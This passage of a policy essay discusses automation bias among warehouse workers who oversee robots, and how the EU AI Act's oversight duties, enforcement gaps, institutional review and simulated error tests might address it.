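Naming automation bias in the law could also suggest that the worker's own thinking is the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workers may over-rely on a robot because its lamp looks the same whether its confidence is high or low, which is a design problem, or because a quota leaves them no time to check, which is a problem of context that the maker may never learn about.

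Article 14 requires makers to enable effective oversight, and Article 26 requires employers to give overseers the training, authority and support to carry it out. If nobody could have caught an error, the worker's failure to catch it is evidence against the maker or employer. Similarly, under the 1989 directive, workers' own safety duties don't reduce the employer's responsibility.

This reply is correct about the law, but whether the law protects workers depends on enforcement, and there the critics have the better argument. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Without a clear test, a maker could claim to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, and an employer could do so by having workers sign that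 they have read it.

One alternative is to move the main check from the individual worker to an institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online essay, describes Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight. The organisation would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the decision would need democratic review and approval. Green wrote about government algorithms, but a works council or safety committee could do something similar for a warehouse robot. Such a body would have time to ask for error rates that a picker in the aisle can't work out.

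Makers and employers could also measure oversight directly by giving trained workers some wrong directions in a simulation at normal working speed and counting how many they catch in time. If workers catch only one wrong green lamp in five, the employer should install the gate or remove the lamp rather than rely on workers as the safeguard or blame the next person who misses one.
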